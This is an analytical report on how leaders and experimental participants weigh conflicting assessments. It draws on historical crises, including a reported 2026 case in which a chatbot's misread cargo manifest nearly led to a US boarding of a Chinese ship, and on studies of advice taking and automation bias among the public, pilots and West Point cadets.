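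The spread between the advisers' estimates can matter if the president can wait. Suppose another week of surveillance would show which adviser was right. If the probability turned out to be 90 percent, he would raid and gain 0.8 points on average. If it was 40 percent, he would stay away and gain nothing. The two outcomes are equally likely beforehand, so waiting is worth 0.4 points on average, 0.1 more than raiding at once. He should wait unless the risk that bin Laden moves or the secret leaks would reduce that average by more than 0.1 points. If both advisers say 65 percent and no obtainable evidence would change their minds, he gains nothing by waiting. Friedman and Zeckhauser see telling these two situations apart as the main use of a statement of confidence.

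However, waiting may not help even when advisers' estimates vary widely. They may disagree because some are more cautious by temperament, or because they remember different past failures, and another week of photographs would not change that. The president would have to ask each adviser what evidence would change their estimate, and whether anyone could collect it in time.

The discussion may also have confused the likelihood that bin Laden was there with confidence in the evidence. The presenter in WUSF's interview says that the CIA's lead analyst put his "confidence level" at 90 or 95 percent, although the figure was supposed to be the likelihood. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2017) write in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making* that analysts and decision-makers often struggle to define confidence. An adviser who says 40 percent might mean that bin Laden is probably somewhere else,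 or might have lowered a higher estimate because the evidence is circumstantial. A president who cannot tell which the adviser means will find the numbers confusing, even if each adviser has reasoned well.

Kay, in *The Point Of Probabilities*, rejects Friedman and Zeckhauser's view that Obama put the odds at about 50-50. Kay cites Obama's later complaint about "probabilities that disguised uncertainty" and takes Obama to have meant that he did not know and that the percentages concealed this.

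The difference matters for judging how well Obama used his advisers. Most of the reported estimates were above 50 percent, and the average of 40, 60 and 95 is 65. If advisers have read much the same evidence, averaging their estimates is reasonable, so if Obama put the chance at 50 percent, he was discounting most of what he had heard. He may have had good reasons to trust the sceptics more. But if he meant that the raid was worth attempting at 50-50 odds, he did not need to decide which of the more optimistic advisers was right, because any estimate above 50 percent justified the raid. Leiter's estimate of 40 percent could change the decision only if Obama thought that chance too low to justify the raid.

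### The Chinese ship, 2026

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report that circulated across the US military claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the episode for CNN that September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

The error began with information from Special Operations Command Pacific, in Hawaii, about the ship's cargo manifest. According to Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*, an analyst at Special Operations Command put the information into a chatbot, which combined it with open sources and classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report, and circulated it. Commanders treated the report as accurate, according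 to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*.

Armed personnel were preparing to board and military aircraft were in the air when officials looked more closely at the report. They discovered that AI had helped produce it and that the chatbot had got the cargo wrong, and they called off the operation. It is unclear what made them look, and none of the accounts describes a second agency or sensor that contradicted the report. The accounts also do not specify how long the report had circulated before officials discovered the error.

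As well as hiding the use of a chatbot, the report's format may have hidden that the same model had interpreted both the open sources and the intercepted signals. These normally count as separate kinds of evidence, so a commander who reads that both point to nuclear components has reason to be more confident. But if the model misunderstood an entry in the manifest, that mistake could have affected how it interpreted everything else. CNN's account isn't detailed enough to show whether this happened.

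This whole account rests on four unnamed sources. According to CNN's text, as quoted in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), all four described the plan to intercept the ship, two described the preparations for boarding, and one of those two and another source described the aircraft. Only one called the report "entirely false" and said that it "almost started a war". The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to CNN's requests for comment, and US Central Command did not immediately respond to a news agency's request, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product.

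Many outlets repeated the story within days, which can make it look better confirmed than it is. Ynet even attributes the boarding preparations and the aircraft to all four sources. These retellings are copies, in the sense used in the previous section's table, so they add no further confirmation.

If the account is right, it is weak evidence that leaders trust AI too much. The analyst seems to have shown automation bias, but the commanders didn't know a chatbot was involved. They trusted a familiar document from their own organisation, and they might have done the same if a tired analyst had misread the manifest without any software.

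### What differed between the cases

| Case | Was there a second source? | Did the decision-maker see a conflict? | Did people know the machine's part? | When did the correction come? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile warning, 1979 | Yes, satellites and radars | Duty officers did, but Carter was not consulted | Yes | Within six to eight minutes |
| USS Vincennes, 1988 | Yes, the ship's own screens and USS Sides | Apparently not | Yes | Weeks after the shooting |
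| Abbottabad, 2011 | Several advisers, probably sharing much of the evidence | Yes | No machine assessment reported | With the raid |
| Chinese ship, 2026 | None reported | Not until shortly before the operation | Not until shortly before the operation | Just before the boarding |

Correct information was available within minutes in both 1979 and 1988, but it reached the people who needed it only in 1979. That year, officers at two other headquarters had their own feeds from the sensors, so they did not depend on NORAD to describe the data. In 1988, Rogers depended on the people in his control room to tell him what the screens showed. A second source therefore protects a decision-maker only if it reaches her by a separate route. If one assistant summarises both independent papers for the minister, her position is closer to Rogers's than to that of the officers in 1979.

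Knowing that a machine was involved also had different effects. In 1979 it gave officers reason to suspect the computer when the display and the sensors disagreed. Rogers's crew knew that their data came from Aegis, but this did not help them because the computer was not at fault. In 2026 officials discovered the chatbot's role in the same review that exposed the error. A label on the report might have prompted that review days earlier, but commanders who see such labels on every report may stop noticing them, and the value of labelling needs separate evidence.

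Of these decision-makers, only Obama is known to have seen the whole disagreement before acting. Carter was not consulted, while Rogers and the commanders in 2026 appear to have heard a single consistent story. Obama's conflicting assessments came from human advisers, over weeks rather than an hour, so these cases offer no direct precedent for a minister with two contradictory AI-supported papers.

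### Why famous cases mislead

People remember these cases because of how they ended. The Vincennes is famous because 290 people died, and the Chinese ship made news because the operation was a near miss. Reporters don't hear about a chatbot's mistake if an analyst's colleague catches it quickly or if nobody ever catches it. Near misses and disasters are therefore overrepresented, and these four cases cannot show how often checks succeed or how often leaders trust the wrong assessment.

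There are signs that most such cases never become public. Marshall Shulman, a senior State Department adviser, said after the 1979 warning that "false alerts of this kind are not a rare occurrence", and he was disturbed by how complacently officials handled them. One of CNN's sources likewise said that the chatbot's error in 2026 was not an isolated case. Neither gave a count from which to estimate a rate.

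Outcomes also distort judgements about who advised well. Because bin Laden was in the compound, the analyst who put the chance at 95 percent now looks much wiser than the adviser who put it at 40. But if Obama had trusted the two equally beforehand, finding bin Laden should have moved him only to about 70-30 in favour of the analyst, since something with a 40 percent chance happens two times in five. An empty house would have been much stronger evidence, favouring the adviser by 12 to 1, because the adviser had given that outcome a 60 percent chance and the analyst only 5 percent.

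The selection is also skewed towards false alarms, since the threatening assessment was false in three of the four cases. A reader who knew only these cases would conclude that leaders should doubt alarms. Cases in which a leader dismissed a true warning and an attack followed would suggest the opposite. An exercise built only on cases like these four would reward players for scepticism, whether or not they had looked at the evidence.

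## How do people weigh advice that conflicts?

In an experiment, researchers can give many people the same question and change only the advice, which nobody could do in the four crises. Most use a design called the judge-advisor system, in which a person, the judge, makes an estimate, receives advice and then gives a final answer. The adviser was originally another person, but *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) describes how researchers now use the design with an AI adviser.

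### Weight of advice

A common measure of how far the advice moved the judge is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose the minister first puts the chance of an attack at 30 percent, reads a paper that puts it at 70 percent, and settles on 40. She has moved 10 of the 40 points between her first estimate and the paper's, so the weight is 0.25. A weight of 0 means she ignored the paper, 0.5 means she moved halfway to its figure, and 1 means she adopted its figure.

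People often adjust their opinions too little in response to advice. In the University of Milano-Bicocca's *AI gives us access to plenty of advice*, Joshua Zonca attributes this partly to an egocentric bias in favour of one's own opinion. People can't adjust partway on a yes-or-no question, so researchers count how often they switch answers. In one experiment in *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents*, people made a visual judgement and then received advice from another person or an algorithm. When the advice contradicted them, they switched about 30 percent of the time. They switched more often when the task was hard and when their first answer was wrong, so they had some sense of when they needed help.

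The formula can mislead when there are two advisers. If the minister starts at 50 percent, reads one paper with an estimate of 30 and another with an estimate of 70, and stays at 50, each paper's weight is zero, as if she had read neither. But she would also stay at 50 if she took both seriously and weighted them equally. A researcher can tell the difference only if the two estimates are unequal distances from her starting point, or if she explains her reasoning.

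### Averaging and choosing

A person with two conflicting estimates can average them or choose one. Suppose there are 10,000 troops near the border, and one system counts 7,000 and the other 12,000. The average, 9,500, is closer to the truth than either count because the errors are in opposite directions and partly cancel. If the systems instead count 12,000 and 16,000, the average is 4,000 too high. Picking one at random gives an error of 2,000 or 6,000, which is also 4,000 on average. Averaging therefore has a smaller expected error than a random pick when the truth lies between the estimates, and the same expected error when it doesn't.

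A judge who knows which adviser is more accurate can do better by following that adviser than by averaging the two. In Soll and Larrick's 2009 model, which *Effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking* discusses, choosing works best when one source is much more accurate, the judge is likely to detect which one, and the other adds little because the two share much of their information. The minister has difficulty telling which system is more accurate because neither has a long record of predicting this neighbour's behaviour.

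Yaniv et al. (2012) explain that averaging reduces random error but not a bias that both sources share. If both systems count the same inflatable decoys, the average will include them. Averaging also suits quantities such as troop numbers better than probabilities that rest on separate evidence, as the earlier example of an alarm and an all-clear showed.

People still average advice less than they should. According to *The Wisdom of Small Crowds* (2012), the evidence as a whole indicates that they prefer to rely on an expert. The paper proposes averaging the opinions of a few of the best advisers as a compromise. In four studies, this did at least as well as averaging the whole panel under a wide range of conditions, and people were willing to do it.

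People are also less likely to average when one of the estimates is their own. In *Judgmental aggregation strategies depend on whether the self is involved*, participants often ignored advice when revising their own estimate but averaged when combining other people's estimates, even though both groups had received identical feedback about past accuracy. A minister who reads both papers before forming a view may therefore weigh them evenly. If she has already told the cabinet that this is a drill, that is now her own estimate, and she may give the attack paper less weight than she should.

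A person's own view can also affect which adviser they believe. Reviewing earlier research, Lu, Wang and Yin note in *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) that people heavily discount advice far from their own opinion. This can be sensible, since an extreme estimate is more likely to be badly wrong. But if their own first estimate is badly wrong, they will also discount the advice that would correct it.

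### Vague agreement or precise contradiction

Two assessments might both give the chance of an attack as "between 30 and 70 percent", or one might give 30 percent and the other 70. The minister is about equally uncertain in both situations, but people do not treat them as equivalent. In three studies reported in *Conflict aversion*, Smithson (1999) found that people generally preferred two vague sources that agreed over two equally believable sources that conflicted, and considered the conflicting sources less credible. But when the possible outcome was bad, preferences were almost evenly split. An attack is a bad outcome, so the preference for sources that agree may be weaker in the minister's case.

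Laure Cabantous found a related effect among insurers, who generally wanted a higher premium when experts gave precise but conflicting probabilities than when the experts agreed on a vague range. In a 2011 study of American insurers, Cabantous and colleagues found this for floods and hurricanes but not for fires. People may feel that they have to pick one of the conflicting figures and that the worst one is the prudent choice. An insurer can respond to the worst figure fairly safely by charging more, but the minister has no equally safe option, because an alert could itself start a confrontation.

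How people respond to conflicting information also depends on the options they are comparing. In *Divergent attitudes toward ambiguous and conflicting information*, participants chose between a small certain payment and a larger uncertain one. Whether the uncertainty came from conflicting sources or a vague range made no difference to their choices. But when they chose directly between a lottery with conflicting information and an otherwise identical one with a vague range, they overwhelmingly chose the vague one.

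A minister who receives two contradictory papers is closer to the first situation, because nobody has offered her a vague version instead. Her staff are closer to the second, because they can choose between sending her both papers and sending a single summary with a range of "between 30 and 70 percent". Conflict aversion may therefore affect what reaches a leader more than what she does with it. This is an inference, since neither experiment included staff who prepared papers for someone else.

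Apparent certainty can also sway people. Baillon et al. (2012) found that people gave extra weight to sources that expressed certainty when others were vague. If the attack paper gives 95 percent and the drill paper gives a wide range, leaders may favor the attack paper for that reason alone, even if the wide range reflects the evidence more faithfully.

### Does a second opinion reduce overreliance?

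People advised by an AI system can accept wrong advice (overreliance) or reject right advice (underreliance). According to *Beyond AI advice* (2026), people may do badly with an AI adviser because they use too little of its advice or because they cannot tell good advice from bad. Making them more suspicious of everything the AI recommends does not help them tell the difference. They will reject more of its mistakes, but also more of its correct answers.

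Lu and colleagues found this pattern in three experiments with online workers in the United States. In the first, 428 people read 20 film reviews and judged whether each was positive or negative. All saw the verdict of an AI model that was right on 15 of the 20. Some also saw a second opinion from an earlier worker. The researchers chose those workers so that their opinions agreed with the AI on 77, 51 or 30 percent of the reviews, depending on the group.

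The second opinions reduced overreliance in all three groups, by 0.26 to 0.44 standard deviations, and reduced it most where disagreement was most frequent. They also increased underreliance, by 0.14 to 0.22 standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one. Accuracy did not change significantly.

In the group with the most agreement, participants accepted the AI's wrong answers about 12 percentage points less often, but rejected its right answers about 6 points more often. Because the AI was wrong on only a quarter of the reviews, the first change raised overall accuracy by 3 points, while the second lowered it by 4.6. If people reacted the same way to any AI, second opinions would improve accuracy only when the AI was right less than about 66 percent of the time, and would reduce it when the AI was right more often than that.

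The second opinions were also poor. The agreement rates imply that the workers who agreed most with the AI were right on about 72 percent of the reviews, slightly less than the AI, and that those who agreed least were right on about 42 percent, which is worse than chance. The experiment therefore shows that bad advice can draw people away from good advice, but not how people would respond to two equally good systems.

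In the second experiment, Lu and colleagues told some of the 516 participants that the second opinion came from another worker and others that it came from another AI model. The label did not significantly change how much people relied on the first AI. All the second opinions came from human workers, so the experiment tested only the effect of the label. *Drivers and influence of social conformity on decision making in human-AI teams* similarly reports that the advisers' accuracy affected people's willingness to follow a majority in the same way whether the advisers were human or AI.

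In the third experiment, with 336 people, participants saw a second opinion only if they asked for one, and slightly more than a third ever did. The researchers matched 31 of those who asked, whose second opinions usually agreed with the AI, to similar people who could not ask. Those who asked accepted 47 percent of the AI's wrong answers, while their matches accepted 61 percent, and they did not reject significantly more of its right answers. This is the most encouraging result of the three experiments, but it comes from an exploratory analysis of 31 pairs, and people who choose to ask may differ from others in ways the matching did not account for.

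### Agreement persuades, whether or not it should

*A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) points out that adding competent, independent advisers makes the majority more reliable but also makes disagreement more frequent. If each adviser is right 70 percent of the time, the majority in a panel of three is right in 78 percent of cases, but the panel is split in 63 percent. With five advisers, the majority is right in 84 percent of cases and the panel is split in 83 percent. A leader who treats every split as a sign of failure will be alarmed most of the time by a panel that is working well.

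In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) tested how people use such panels. They recruited 348 Japanese online workers, 260 of them for the main study. Each worker answered 50 questions of one type: whether an American earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether someone at a speed-dating event wanted to see a partner again. The workers gave a first answer, read the predictions and reasons of one, three or five AI systems, and answered again. Each system was right on exactly 70 percent of the questions, compared with 64 percent for the workers' first answers.

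People with three advisers were slightly more accurate than people with one on the income questions (73.7 percent compared with 70.6 percent). They also did better on the dating questions, but there was no significant difference on reoffending. Having five advisers instead of one did not significantly improve accuracy on any task.

Unanimity had a much larger effect than the number of advisers. The table shows how often people with three advisers dropped their first answer when the majority opposed it.

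| Task | All three systems right | All three systems wrong | Split panel, majority right | Split panel, majority wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 90% | 79% | 46% | 40% |
| Reoffending | 54% | 58% | 31% | 25% |
| Dating | 59% | 68% | 37% | 35% |

A split panel made people less likely to follow a wrong majority, but also much less likely to follow a right one. On the income questions, they gave up a correct answer 40 percent of the time when a split panel's majority was wrong, compared with 79 percent when all three systems were wrong. In every row, people followed right and wrong majorities at fairly similar rates, so they had little ability to tell them apart. The figures for wrong unanimous panels are the least certain, because such panels were rare and people varied a great deal.

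One dissenter among five advisers reduced switching on the reoffending questions from 67 to 38 percent. When the panel split three to two, advice no longer improved accuracy on any task, and on the income and reoffending questions it left people less confident than they were before reading it. The minister's position is closer to the three-to-two split than to the lone dissent, because two papers that contradict each other have no majority.

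Tsuchiya and Baba did not randomly assign people to unanimous or split panels. The systems agreed on some questions and disagreed on others, and when they all agreed they were usually right. Following them in those cases was mostly sensible, so the study cannot show whether people would be influenced as much by agreement that was unrelated to accuracy.

A German experiment tested this question with a setup unusually close to the minister's two papers. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people in Germany and Austria whether the prices of used cars were reasonable. GPT-5.1 gave one verdict from the photographs, another from the specifications and an overall verdict from both. Half the participants saw only the overall verdict, and the other half saw all three. The researchers selected the cars so that agreement between the photograph and specification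 verdicts did not make the overall verdict more likely to be right. It was right 75 percent of the time either way.

Participants still treated agreement between the two partial verdicts as confirmation. When the verdicts agreed, showing them led people to accept right advice more often (80.0 percent of the time, up from 70.8) and to reject wrong advice less often (25.0 percent, down from 37.5). Accuracy still rose by 3.8 points because the AI was right three times out of four. With an AI that was right only half the time, the same changes would have reduced accuracy by almost 2 points.

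When the partial verdicts conflicted, showing people the conflict barely changed how often they rejected wrong advice. They rejected it 46.7 percent of the time when they saw the conflict and 46.2 percent when they didn't. Mishra and colleagues had expected a visible conflict to prompt people to look harder.

The participants had some reason to ignore the conflict. They always had an overall verdict, which appeared to settle the disagreement, and nobody told them what a conflict meant or whether their earlier answers had been right. Ignoring it also did them no harm, because conflict carried no information in this experiment. The minister has no third paper that combines the photographs and the radio traffic. If all-source analysts gave her one, the German result suggests that she might follow it and pay little attention to the disagreement between the two sources.

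This result seems to contradict Lu and colleagues' finding that a disagreeing second opinion makes people rely less on an AI. The results may differ because an outside adviser opposed the AI's final answer in the film-review experiments, while the conflict in the car experiment was between parts of a system that had already reached its conclusion. The studies also differ on the effect of agreement. Lu and colleagues found that people did not rely more on the AI when the second opinion agreed with it, perhaps because they had seen the two disagree on other reviews and had come to trust the AI less in general. No experiment has yet compared the two designs directly.

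Conflict may be easier to use when it appears within a single explanation, because it gives the reader something more specific to check than two bare verdicts would. Mishra and colleagues cite an experiment in which such inconsistencies made people rely less on wrong answers in particular. In the interviews for *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), participants named inconsistencies as one influence on their reliance, including cases where ChatGPT changed its answer when they challenged it.

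### Do people pick the answer they wanted?

When advisers split on a yes-or-no question, at least one of them agrees with what the person already believed, so anyone who wants to keep their opinion can find support for it. People in Tsuchiya and Baba's study kept their first answers far more often when the panel was split, as one would expect if they were choosing the adviser who agreed with them.

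This behaviour could reflect wishful selection, but it is also close to what a careful person would do. Take someone who is right 64 percent of the time and has three independent advisers who are each right 70 percent of the time. If all three contradict her, there is about an 88 percent chance that they are right, and she should switch. If two contradict her and one agrees, the chance that the majority is right is only about 57 percent, so she loses little accuracy by keeping her own answer. The real panels were not fully independent, which further weakens the case for switching.

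The other two studies cannot be used to test this, because their participants did not record an opinion before they saw the advice. Participants in all three studies also did not have much reason to want a particular answer. The Japanese workers, for example, gained nothing if a stranger earned more than $50,000. A minister, by contrast, may badly want the brigades to be on exercise, because an alert would be expensive and she has promised voters that there will be no war. To detect wishful selection, researchers would have to record both the answer people hoped for and the answer they believed, and then vary which adviser supported the hoped-for answer.

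Two papers report milder signs that people use AI advice to confirm what they already think. *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, a study of clinicians, reports that when clinicians agreed with AI information, it most often confirmed an assessment or plan they already had. Some said this made them more confident. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites earlier work in which people examined an AI's reasoning less closely when they agreed with its conclusion. For the minister, this would mean checking the drill paper for mistakes less closely than the attack paper.

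### Can online workers stand in for leaders?

Some participants in the film-review experiments were in a situation far from a leader's. The 20 reviews had at least 280 words each, or at least 5,600 in total. The median participant in the first experiment finished everything, including the instructions and the final survey, in 176 seconds. Reading every review in that time would require about 1,900 words a minute, several times faster than most adults read. Many participants must have skimmed the reviews or relied on the verdicts beside them, which fits Lu and colleagues' suspicion that people used the level of agreement as a shortcut.

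The other two studies required more of participants. The German participants had experience of buying or assessing used cars, had to look at each listing for at least 20 seconds, and took a median of 17 minutes. The Japanese study took about 50 minutes and checked that people had read each system's reasons. The effect of agreement appeared in both, so haste alone does not explain it. Even so, these participants lost nothing if they misjudged a used car, and each made many small decisions rather than the single large one a minister faces.

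Expertise may change how often people defer to advice without making them better at judging when to defer. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, doctors diagnosed images of the ear and then saw an AI recommendation. When it contradicted their first diagnosis, professors accepted it 66 percent of the time and senior residents 84 percent. But when they rejected it, the professors' final diagnosis was correct in only 11 of 26 cases, and the senior residents' in 14 of 30. These samples are small, and the study doesn't show how experts choose between two AI advisers, because the doctors had only one. Experiments with officer cadets are a better guide to automation bias in military decisions, though ministers may respond differently from cadets.

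Some effects probably run in the same direction for leaders, who are as capable as anyone of mistaking two copies of one opinion for confirmation, particularly when they have an hour and can't see how the papers were made. The sizes of the effects almost certainly differ. Tsuchiya and Baba note that real decisions in medicine or law involve longer deliberation, and they think disagreement between AI systems could have a stronger effect there. Accountability could also lead a leader to scrutinise the papers more closely, or to favour whichever would be easier to defend at an inquiry.

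Unlike the participants in these experiments, a leader can also question an adviser, request another photograph or postpone the answer. Lu and colleagues came closest to allowing this by letting people request a second opinion, but most never did.

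## Do officials and officers trust machines too much or too little?

Much of the early research on automation bias studied pilots, who worked with automated advice long before intelligence analysts did. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots of computerised "glass cockpit" aircraft fly scenarios that tested separately for errors of omission (missing what the computer did not report) and commission (acting on its false output). The researchers attributed both kinds of error to pilots using the machine's cues instead of actively looking for information.

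### Missed events and wrong instructions

The clearest numbers come from an experiment with 80 students on a simplified flight simulator, which Skitka describes in *Automation*, a report to NASA. The students used a joystick to follow a moving target, pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on a map, and watched four gauges for readings in the red. One group also had an automated aid that announced these events and told them how to respond. The researchers warned this group that the aid could fail, but said the gauges and the map were always right.

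Each student faced 100 events. The aid handled 88 correctly, failed to announce six and gave wrong instructions on six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18. Both groups faced the same six events, so general inattention cannot explain the difference. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although checking the gauges or the map would have shown that each one was wrong. Nearly a quarter of them followed all six, and only one person followed none.

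The aid still improved performance overall. Students who had it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those who did not. They did better on routine events but worse on the rare ones where the aid failed. That may be a good trade if all events matter equally, but a warning service exists mainly to catch rare events such as an invasion, and missing one would outweigh five more correct reports on routine manoeuvres.

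The students underrated the aid, estimating that it announced 81 percent of events when it announced 94 percent, but they still repeated most of its mistakes. Their reliance therefore did not come from a high opinion of it. However, those who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the monitoring made more errors of both kinds. So if officials say in a questionnaire that they distrust AI, that is poor evidence that they will check its output.

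Errors of omission are also not always the user's fault. Alberdi et al. (2009) warn that a term like "over-reliance" can misrepresent why people make errors with computer support, and that training addresses only some of the causes. Users may miss a threat because they reasonably treat a good system's silence as evidence that there is none. In the earlier example of 1,000 troop movements, an all-clear lowered the chance of an attack from 10 percent to about 1 percent. If a minister's staff then turn to other work and an attack follows, they may have weighed the all-clear correctly and been unlucky.

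### Why a dependable system can make people less careful

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh found that, after about 20 minutes, people were substantially worse at noticing failures in automation whose reliability stayed constant than in automation whose reliability varied. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, whose West Point study appears below, cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which similarly found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate aids than with aids that alternated between high and low accuracy.

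Checking a machine's reports takes effort, and if the machine is right 19 times out of 20, that effort usually turns up nothing. An analyst with other work piling up learns to put her attention elsewhere. If the machine has bad spells, its recent failures give her a reason to keep checking. Competing work seems to be necessary for people to stop checking, because Parasuraman and colleagues found that people whose only task was monitoring noticed failures very efficiently, whatever the pattern of reliability. A minister in a crisis is also dealing with allies, parliament and the press, so she is closer to the participants who had other tasks.

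Staff can show more automation bias and still make fewer mistakes. Suppose an image-recognition system is wrong in 20 of 100 reports and the staff catch half of those errors, so ten get through. A more accurate system is wrong in only four, but the staff have relaxed and catch just one. Although they now accept 75 percent of the machine's errors instead of 50 percent, only three get through. The more accurate system is still the better choice unless its remaining errors are the most dangerous ones, which is what an adversary who stages radio traffic is trying to bring about.

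### Training and a second pair of eyes

Having a second person watch the machine did little to reduce errors when Skitka tested 144 students, 48 working alone and 96 in pairs. Pairs missed about as many unannounced events as single students and followed about as many wrong instructions. In each pair, the pilot flew the simulator and pressed all the buttons, while the co-pilot helped watch for events and also worked through multiplication problems.

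The result is weak evidence about groups in which each member brings separate information. Both students in each pair watched the same screen and had other work. In the false missile warning of 1979, by contrast, the officers who doubted NORAD's display had their own data from the sensors. The student pairs are more like a minister and an adviser who read the same summary together.

The same experiment compared three kinds of training. Some students learned that they could check the aid's instructions, others learned that they had to, and a third group also learned about the two errors and how to avoid them. The third group followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 among students who learned only that they could check. Ordering students to check did not significantly reduce the errors, and neither did adding the word "Verify" to every instruction on the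 screen. No form of training reduced the number of events that students missed.

Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, is more pessimistic, concluding that automation bias affects novices and experts, individuals and teams, and that training or instructions cannot prevent it. The two findings are compatible if "prevent" means "eliminate", since even Skitka's best-trained students followed more than 40 percent of the wrong instructions. Her results also suggest why omissions are harder to reduce. A wrong instruction gives a trained person something to check, but nothing prompts them to look for a missed event.

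### The nine-country study

These students handled simulated flights rather than judging an adversary. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied the question in national security with a much larger group. They surveyed about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries: Britain, France, Sweden, Russia, China, Japan, South Korea, Australia and the United States. The samples were representative of all adults, except in Russia and China, where they covered only urban adults.

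Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's, using features such as the shape of its wings and tail. They first practised on five aircraft with no time limit and learned after each whether they had been right. They then completed ten test rounds, five easier and five harder. In each round they had ten or seven seconds to look at a partly hidden aircraft, and in the harder rounds a feature could be hidden completely.

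In most rounds, participants gave an answer, received a recommendation from either "a human analyst" or "an AI algorithm", and could then change their answer or keep it. In the other rounds they received no recommendation, and their first answer stood. The survey described some advisers as having "undergone extensive testing and training" and others as "still undergoing testing". The researchers randomized the type of adviser, its description and whether its recommendation was correct.

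People switched their answers 23 percent of the time when they had the chance. They switched more often for extensively tested advisers, and among those they followed the human most often. When the advisers were still being tested, people followed the AI more often than the human. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that people hold humans and machines to different standards, and may prefer a half-trained algorithm to a half-trained person.

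Horowitz and Kahn mainly wanted to know how experience with AI affected whether people switched after AI advice. They combined each participant's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and practical experience into an index of AI background. With other factors held at their averages, people with the least background had a 20 percent chance of switching. The chance rose to 25 percent as background increased, then fell to 16 percent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn read this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject are overconfident. On their account, beginners are wary of AI, people with some exposure trust it too much, and the most experienced rely on it about as much as they should.

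The pattern in switching is clearer than this explanation of it. Switching was sometimes the right choice, because half of the eight types of recommendation were correct. Participants had also identified only 53 percent of the practice aircraft correctly, barely better than guessing between two answers. People who know they are nearly guessing have good reason to take advice, and a low rate of switching would not show that they had judged the adviser well.

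A separate result on accuracy better supports the explanation. Horowitz and Kahn looked at people who had done poorly during practice, and compared how often an AI recommendation led them to correct a mistake with how often it led them to abandon a right answer. Corrections made up about half of these switches among people with little AI background, and nearly 70 percent among those with the most. People with more experience therefore seem to have been better at judging when to follow the machine, at least among those who needed help.

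The top end of the curve is less certain because it is based on few highly experienced people. Three-quarters of participants scored below about 0.31 on an index that runs from 0 to 1, and only 25 of some 9,000 gave fully correct answers to both knowledge questions. The study also did not assign participants their experience, so people with a programming background may differ from others in ways unrelated to AI.

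Horowitz and Kahn defend their use of the general public partly by arguing that fairly junior personnel, not White House officials, identify aircraft. This is reasonable for their task, but it also limits how far the result applies to a minister, who has an hour instead of ten seconds and can't use a chart of wing shapes to work out what the brigades intend.

### The West Point cadets

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same aircraft task to cadets at West Point. The director of a compulsory international relations course emailed 529 cadets, and 236 completed the survey in return for a small course bonus. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 people from the nine-country survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They thought that either the pressure to decide quickly on an automated battlefield might make future officers too trusting, or their training might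 protect them from this.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Year of survey | 2025 | 2022 |
| Men | 72% | 43% |
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| AI background index (0 to 1) | 0.41 | 0.25 |
| Switched after advice | 6.5% | 11.6% |
| Switched when the adviser had "extensive testing" | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Switched when the adviser was "still undergoing testing" | 4.6% | 11.4% |
| Estimated chance of following wrong AI advice | 8.3% | 18.2% |

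The cadets switched about half as often as the public. (The summary tables in the paper give higher rates, 14 percent for cadets and 23 percent for the public, but still show the cadets switching less.) The cadets switched nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested, whereas the description made little difference to the public. Neither group treated human and AI advisers very differently.

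Kahn and colleagues measured automation bias in the easier rounds, where participants could check the AI's advice against the visible features. After adjusting for age, sex, attitudes to AI, AI background and practice score, they estimated that cadets had an 8.3 percent chance of switching to a wrong answer on the AI's advice (95 percent confidence interval 4.4 to 12.1), compared with 18.2 percent for the public (15.0 to 21.3). They conclude that the cadets' trust better matched the AI's reliability, and suggest that military education may be the reason.

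### Were the cadets really better calibrated?

The study gives good evidence that these cadets followed wrong advice less often than this group of young people, but weaker evidence about why. Researchers cannot randomly assign people to West Point, and the groups differed in much more than military training. The public respondents came from nine countries and answered in 2022, before AI tools spread widely over the next three years. Kahn and colleagues reply that identifying aircraft does not depend on knowledge of technology, and that the average person's understanding of AI has probably changed little. The first point is sound, but the second is doubtful for people under 26 with a university education, who are likely to have encountered the new tools early.

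The cadets were also much better at the task. They identified 77 percent of the practice aircraft correctly, compared with 52 percent for the other group, so they had more reason to trust their own judgment. Adjusting for practice scores should account for part of this, and the gap remained after the adjustment. But the practice rounds had no time limit and no hidden features, so the scores may not capture how much more confident the cadets were under pressure.

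The training explanation is also hard to square with the finding that AI background had no significant effect once the analysis accounted for being a cadet. If learning about AI protects people, those with higher AI background scores should have made fewer errors, whichever group they belonged to. The protection could still come from military training in decision-making, which the score does not measure, or from the selection of cadets, their nationality, or the fact that fewer than half of those invited chose to take part.

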